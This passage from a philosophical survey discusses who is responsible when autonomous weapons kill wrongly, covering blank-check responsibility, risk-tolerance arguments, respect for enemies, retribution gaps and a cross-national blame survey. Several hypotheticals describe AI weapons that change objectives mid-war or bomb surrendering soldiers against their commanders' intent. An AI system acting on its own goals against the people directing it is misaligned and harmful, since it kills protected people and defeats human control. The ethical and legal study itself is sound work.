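Roff's claim about control is easier to dispute. The commander decides whether to launch the aircraft, where to send it and what weapons it carries. None of this determines which people it will attack, but it does determine who is at risk. A commander of human soldiers can't determine their choices either. If this amount of control is enough with soldiers, it is not obvious why it should be too little with machines. (One difference is that she can threaten soldiers with punishment. On the other hand, she can't ask an engineer to reprogram them.)

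The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that learning reduces human control without necessarily eliminating it. Engineers can prevent a weapon from learning during a mission (Miller 2025). An army can also give it a small payload and a short range, and use it only in areas that civilians left long ago. These measures would prevent much of what goes wrong in Roff's scenario, where the robots change their objectives mid-war. They would be less effective against a machine that already had its own goals at launch.

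Miller also treats unpredictability as a reason for blame. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and could kill many people, and they used it anyway, they are morally responsible for the unjust deaths that result, even if they couldn't tell when it would go wrong or whom it would kill. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. In an April policy note, *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, Miller (2025) states that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. In the journal article, published that October, Miller says only that this is arguable.

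To explain how people share responsibility, Miller describes a drone strike on a terrorist who is planting a bomb. A soldier reports a man digging, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the death. This account works well here because they all aim to kill the man if he is planting a bomb. But nobody who helped to launch Sparrow's aircraft aimed to kill soldiers who had surrendered. They jointly took a risk, so the question is again whether that risk was reasonable.

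Even if the commander did nothing wrong, Miller can still call them responsible, because he distinguishes being responsible for an outcome from being blameworthy for it. The commander could then owe the victims' families an explanation, and perhaps an apology. That would be a real form of responsibility, but it would not give a war crimes court grounds to convict anyone.

### Blank-check responsibility

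Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept nearly all of Sparrow's argument, including his claim that it would be unfair simply to assign the blame to the commander. But they think a sufficiently senior person, such as a president or a general, could volunteer to accept it.

Champagne and Tonkens propose that an official publicly agree in advance to accept the blame for whatever the weapons do, however unpredictable they are. The agreement would be a condition of holding the office, in return for its prestige. It would have to be informed and free, and anyone who forced the official to sign would arguably be responsible instead. The official would also get the credit when the weapons behaved well. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. They admit that it resembles scapegoating, because it links a person to an act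 she did not cause, but they say that consent removes the unfairness.

Their main precedent is a ship's captain, who accepts blame for her officers' actions even when nobody can trace those actions back to her. They can therefore accept Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers. Parents are responsible for their young children even though the children make their own choices, and an explicit contract would link the official to the machine even more closely.

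The proposal also gives officials a reason to be careful. A president who doubts that the weapons will work as intended should refuse to sign, and nobody should deploy them unless someone signs. Champagne and Tonkens, who do not endorse the weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept these terms, and think the answers might be enough to halt development.

This incentive depends on the official expecting to be punished. Kony has been a named suspect for more than twenty years and has not stood trial. A president who is losing a war might sign almost anything, and might be out of reach of any court if she won. In reply to a similar worry, Champagne and Tonkens argue that leaders learn from past disasters, so fewer would sign after each one.

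### Can someone agree to deserve blame?

Consent can make someone liable. If you guarantee a friend's loan and he defaults, it is fair to make you pay, but nobody thinks that you defaulted. Similarly, a father who offered to serve his son's prison sentence for murder would not become a murderer. The blank check may likewise make it fair to penalize the official without making her guilty of the killings.

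Champagne and Tonkens would point out that their official also approves the use of the weapons, so she is not a bystander. That's true, but then it is unclear what her signature adds. If two generals launch identical aircraft with identical information, and both aircraft bomb surrendering soldiers, a general who signed has fewer grounds to object to her punishment than one who didn't. It's hard to believe that she is also more blameworthy. The same doubt applies to the ship's captain. She may lose her command because of what her crew did, but if one of them murders somebody on shore, we don't think of her as a murderer.

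Champagne and Tonkens anticipate the objection that their contract is good policy but doesn't create a real moral link. They answer that the objection assumes a person is responsible for an act only if they caused it or have some similar connection to it, and they suggest dropping this assumption for automated warfare.

Whether we can drop it depends on a broader disagreement about responsibility. On one view, being responsible comes before being held responsible. Whether a person deserves blame is a fact about what she did, knew and controlled, and blaming her is fair only when it matches that fact. A contract signed beforehand can't change it, any more than a confession can make an innocent person guilty. On the other view, holding people responsible comes first. To be responsible is to be someone our practices of blame properly apply to, and since people made these practices, they can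 extend them to new cases. Someone who holds this second view may accept the blank check as a new way of being responsible, but someone who holds the first will think the signer is just being paid well to take blame she doesn't deserve.

Even on the second view, the proposal may not work, because our existing practices include excuses. We normally let people off when they took every reasonable precaution and could not have known what would happen, and an official who signs a blank check gives up that excuse in advance. People sometimes do this when their money or jobs are at stake, but it is less clear that they could do it for murder.

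The proposal better satisfies one of Sparrow's reasons for requiring responsibility, which is respect for our enemies. A president who signs publicly, and means it, has accepted responsibility for the decision to kill them. The families of the dead could demand answers from her, though she might be unable to tell them why the aircraft attacked.

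## Must someone be to blame for every wrongful death?

Sparrow's first premise is that an army may use a weapon only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes. Having a commander or president take the blame helps only if this premise is right. Some critics reject it because we build bridges and take medicines even though both sometimes kill people through nobody's fault.

Simpson and Müller begin with the example of a bridge. Its engineers design it for certain conditions, such as temperatures from –20 to 50°C, a life of 100 years and vehicles of up to five tons. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the degree of reliability that law or morality requires of a system. We set it by weighing the cost of a stronger bridge against the value of having one, the harm a collapse would do and who would suffer it. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across and the bridge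 falls, the driver is responsible. If it falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the public inspector too. But the bridge might collapse after rain so heavy that it comes only once in 300 years. No one is to blame for those deaths, because building for such rain would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

For some products, a single failure is very weak evidence of unreliability. If a patient called Andy hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, we need to know how many other patients hallucinated before we can say whether the drug is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller consider the company that sells it responsible for Andy's hallucinations, because it knows that the drug will harm a few people. The company may owe him compensation, but it isn't blameworthy if the drug is as safe as morality requires.

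Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. Suppose a robot is morally permitted to attack up to one civilian for every 100 combatants, and it stays within that limit. Then nobody is to blame for the dead civilians. The robot infringed their right not to be attacked, but Simpson and Müller deny that the killings were unjust. They compare these deaths to that of a worker on a side track when someone diverts a runaway trolley to save five others.

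This account covers machines that are less autonomous than Sparrow's and cannot revise the goals their programmers set. It doesn't excuse the bombing of the surrendering soldiers, which was not a malfunction. If a machine is almost fully autonomous, Simpson and Müller blame the people who deploy it.

### Is the risk fair?

Perfect reliability might instead be morally required, and then someone would be to blame for every civilian a robot killed. There is a decent case for this, because robots protect the soldiers of the army that owns them, while enemy civilians face a new risk that they never agreed to and seem to gain nothing from. Simpson and Müller imagine a world based on *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars and all the other animals walk. In that world, someone, usually a Toad, is to blame whenever a car hits a pedestrian.

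Their reply uses an example that they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so we should expect 40 deaths if we do nothing. We can choose among four policies:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
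| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F should save nine more lives than E, but it makes 1 million people five times as likely to die as before. They can complain that F makes everyone else safer by putting them in more danger. Nobody has this complaint about G, which removes the risk that half the population faces under E and halves it for the rest. H would be fairer still, because it spreads the risk of the same ten deaths equally, and Simpson and Müller think that we should choose it if we can.

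Simpson and Müller liken robot weapons to G. The soldiers who stay at home no longer face any risk, and the enemy's civilians face less than before. Nothing like H is available, because robots can take soldiers off the battlefield but not civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the robots put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and that the risk be as low as technologically feasible. They expect some robots to meet both conditions, most obviously in air-to-air combat and underwater, where there are few civilians. They leave open whether robots would generally be safer than soldiers.

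The comparison with G depends on the starting point. Robots may reduce the risk to civilians compared with an invasion by human soldiers, but they increase it compared with no invasion. Simpson and Müller use the example of a dam that might burst but still makes a valley safer from floods. But the dam's builders didn't cause the floods, whereas the army offering civilians a safer weapon is also the one threatening them. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) makes a similar objection to the claim that civilians would consent to robots. He argues that if they must choose between robots and poorly trained 19-year-olds with guns, their consent is in many ways coerced. This objection is very strong against an aggressor, but much weaker against an army that is fighting a just war and would fight it even without robots.

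The number of wars also matters. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that robots could make governments too willing to fight. They treat this as a separate objection, though it seems to bear directly on their first condition. If robots halved the risk to civilians in each war but there were three times as many wars, civilians would be in more danger than before.

### How much does Sparrow have to deny?

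Sparrow can accept much of this. He allows that no one is responsible for some deaths in war, and condemns only weapons that typically leave no one responsible. He could tolerate an underwater robot that very occasionally mistakes a trawler for a warship, especially since an officer chose where to send it. He also asks that someone be responsible, which is possible without blame. Simpson and Müller's drug company, for example, is responsible for its product's side effects but not blameworthy for them.

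Sparrow and Simpson and Müller disagree about deaths that an army can predict but for which no one is to blame. At a rate of one civilian for every 100 combatants, an army that attacks 10,000 combatants should expect to attack about 100 civilians. Whether the army has distributed this risk fairly is what matters to Simpson and Müller. Sparrow would also want to know who is responsible for each death.

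### Honest mistakes by human soldiers

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller made a similar argument about criminal law in 2023. A soldier who destroys a civilian vehicle because he mistakes it for an enemy tank has not committed a war crime, and neither has a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller argues that an accountability gap for autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for human soldiers, and he expects the machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

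The international lawyer Marta Bo published a reply, *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapons systems), in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in 2025. She agrees that the existing gap is real but denies that it is inevitable. Everyone involved in an air strike can think somebody else was at fault. For example, the commander may blame the intelligence, while the person who estimated the casualties may blame pressure from the commander. Calling the result a mistake may hide failures that the armed forces could have prevented.

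Bo also doubts that we can compare human and machine errors, partly because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors. When a target is wrong, it's also hard to say whether the human or the software made the mistake. Bo cites a +972 Magazine report on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets, in which a source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. Bo expects prosecutions to focus more on people who failed to supervise such systems or took risks they could have foreseen.

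Bo is right that the law's poor record isn't a moral standard. But Heller's comparison still has some force. Even an ideal court would acquit a soldier who took every care and made an honest mistake, and we don't conclude from this that it is wrong to use soldiers.

The size of a responsibility gap can also be measured in two ways, as a number of deaths or as a proportion of them. Suppose human soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign, 50 of them through blameless mistakes. Robots would kill 40, and nobody would be to blame for any of them. The robots reduce the number of deaths for which nobody is to blame from 50 to 40, but increase the proportion from half to all. The robots seem to do better on Heller's test, but the soldiers do better on Sparrow's, because the robots typically leave no one responsible. Yet it is hard to believe that we should accept 60 more deaths to have someone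 to blame for 50 of the 100.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs doubts that there is a very good reason to care about blame. He considers two reasons to worry about responsibility gaps, that they have bad consequences and that they violate *jus in bello*, and rejects both. The consequences do look manageable in some cases. We punish soldiers partly to deter others, but an army can ground or reprogram a faulty aircraft, and courts can make manufacturers pay without proof of fault. It is harder to find another way to show respect for the enemy, which Sparrow later made the basis of his objection.

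### From blame to respect

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow concedes that robots might distinguish military targets from civilian ones better than humans do in some settings, such as combat at sea or in the air. He also suspects that his argument about responsibility depends on a stronger kind of autonomy than some planned weapons will have. He now wants an objection that applies to any weapon that chooses its targets without human oversight and is complex enough to leave some doubt about which ones it will attack.

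Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1972 that we must treat even the people we are trying to kill as persons. Sparrow thinks this requires some relationship between the killer and the person killed. A soldier who holds fire because the woman in his sights is a medic recognises that she has a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes the choice, Sparrow writes, in a sense "there is no one who decides" whether she lives or dies.

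This version of the argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the relationship is between its targets and the officer who launched it. That officer doesn't know who the targets will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away. Sparrow admits it may be unfair to reject robots on this ground while accepting such missiles. He adds that it's hard to call a machine a mere tool while praising it for making complex decisions on its own.

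Sparrow also offers an argument that works even if the robot is a tool. What counts as respect depends partly on shared social understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Societies differ about what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thinks most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone is profoundly disrespectful. If so, a general who accepts all the blame has still shown disrespect by sending the robot.

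The evidence about public opinion is fairly thin. In the 2013 American survey that Sparrow cites, 39% of respondents strongly opposed autonomous weapons and 16% somewhat opposed them, but the pollsters didn't ask why. In a 2021 survey, Human Rights Watch did ask, and about two-thirds of opponents said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. That objection is closer to what Sparrow needs, though it still isn't quite a view about respect.

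Conventions can also change. Simpson and Müller, replying to an earlier version of the argument, point out that hardly anyone still considers artillery disrespectful, and that shoppers who disliked self-checkout machines soon got used to them. They expect the same to happen with robots. Sparrow thinks that if the campaign for a ban succeeds, outrage at robots killing people is more likely to grow than to fade, even as people get used to robots in civilian life. But he concedes in a note that if the campaign fails, public revulsion may fade as robots become a familiar part of war, and his argument would then eventually lapse. This concession is awkward for someone who wants to classify the weapons as evil in themselves, because armies might make them acceptable just by using them for long enough.

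Jenkins and Purves, in *Robots and Respect* (2016), argue that there is no real difference here between robots and the weapons we already accept. They also suggest that if an army may send soldiers, and robots would probably kill fewer civilians, sending the robots is compatible with respect. A later reply, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022), accepts that conventions matter but gives them less weight than Sparrow does. If the enemy had a religious objection to being shot with ammunition that contains copper, we would have some reason to use other ammunition if it worked equally well, but not if copper would end the war sooner and with much less suffering. Similarly, public revulsion seems to be a reason not to use robots, but probably not a strong enough one if they would save many civilians.

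### The wish to punish someone

Even if nobody deserves blame, people may want to blame somebody. John Danaher calls this conflict a retribution gap. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, gives the example of a 2018 accident in Arizona, in which a self-driving car hit and killed a woman named Elaine Herzberg. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

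Danaher accepts that if no one deserves punishment, no one has escaped it, but he worries that people may find a scapegoat or lose trust in courts that refuse to convict anyone. Critics of retributive punishment may also use such cases to argue against it, which troubles Danaher because he thinks wrongdoers deserve to be punished. So a responsibility gap could have bad consequences even if nothing is wrong with the gap itself.

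Kraaijeveld thinks we should learn to control these feelings, much as we try to control implicit biases. He borrows an evolutionary account on which we get angry at wrongdoers because punishing them had useful effects. If it is right, our anger is poor evidence that punishment is worthwhile apart from its effects. This argument would apply to human murderers as well as robots, so anyone who accepts it has to rethink much more than killer robots.

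Kneer and Christen tested how people assign blame in Sparrow's own case. They recruited 398 people online and excluded those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers, which left 307 participants (103 in the US, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany). Participants read about a General Smith, who sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory. The pilot instead bombs a column of surrendering soldiers and kills them all. In one version the pilot is Woods, an experienced human, and in the other it is EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Each participant read one version, chosen at random, and rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

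The table shows the differences in moral responsibility between the two versions, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A difference of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large. The combined figures come from Kneer and Christen's 2023 draft.

| Difference in ratings | All | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pilot rated higher than AI pilot | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
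| General rated higher with AI pilot than with human pilot | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Participants held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but still partly responsible. Its average responsibility rating was significantly above 4, the midpoint of the scale, in the US and Germany, and about at the midpoint in Japan. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that we "typically baulk" at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible, but these participants did not reject it.

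The general's average rating was significantly above the midpoint in all three countries when he sent the AI, but only in Japan when he sent the human pilot. Kneer and Christen nevertheless write that people partly excuse commanders who work with AI. But the general received more blame when he sent the AI than when he sent the human pilot. The results support their claim only in the sense that the general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot did.

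Kneer and Christen found no significant difference between the two versions when they averaged the ratings of pilot and general (*d* = 0.16). Participants seem to have moved some of the blame from the pilot to the general. But they still gave a lot of blame to the machine, and if machines can't deserve blame, that part of the gap remains.

These results don't show who deserves blame. If the general could not have foreseen the bombing, 307 people blaming him would not make him guilty. We also don't know why participants gave the ratings they did. They may have thought it reckless to send an AI, or felt that someone had to answer for the deaths. The questions were about responsibility, so the study doesn't directly measure the desire to punish that Danaher describes. (The draft also notes that psychologists have mixed evidence on whether people are natural retributivists.) But the results make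 scapegoating a realistic worry. A public with these attitudes might demand that a careful general be convicted, or let a careless one shift some of the blame to the machine.

Surveys are more relevant to Sparrow's later argument, because public attitudes help to determine what counts as disrespect. The experiment gives that argument little support. Participants rated the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an AI. If they found death by robot especially degrading, we might expect them to rate the AI's attack as worse. But they may have thought that bombing soldiers who have surrendered is so wrong that it hardly matters who does it. A better test would use the lawful killing of an enemy soldier.
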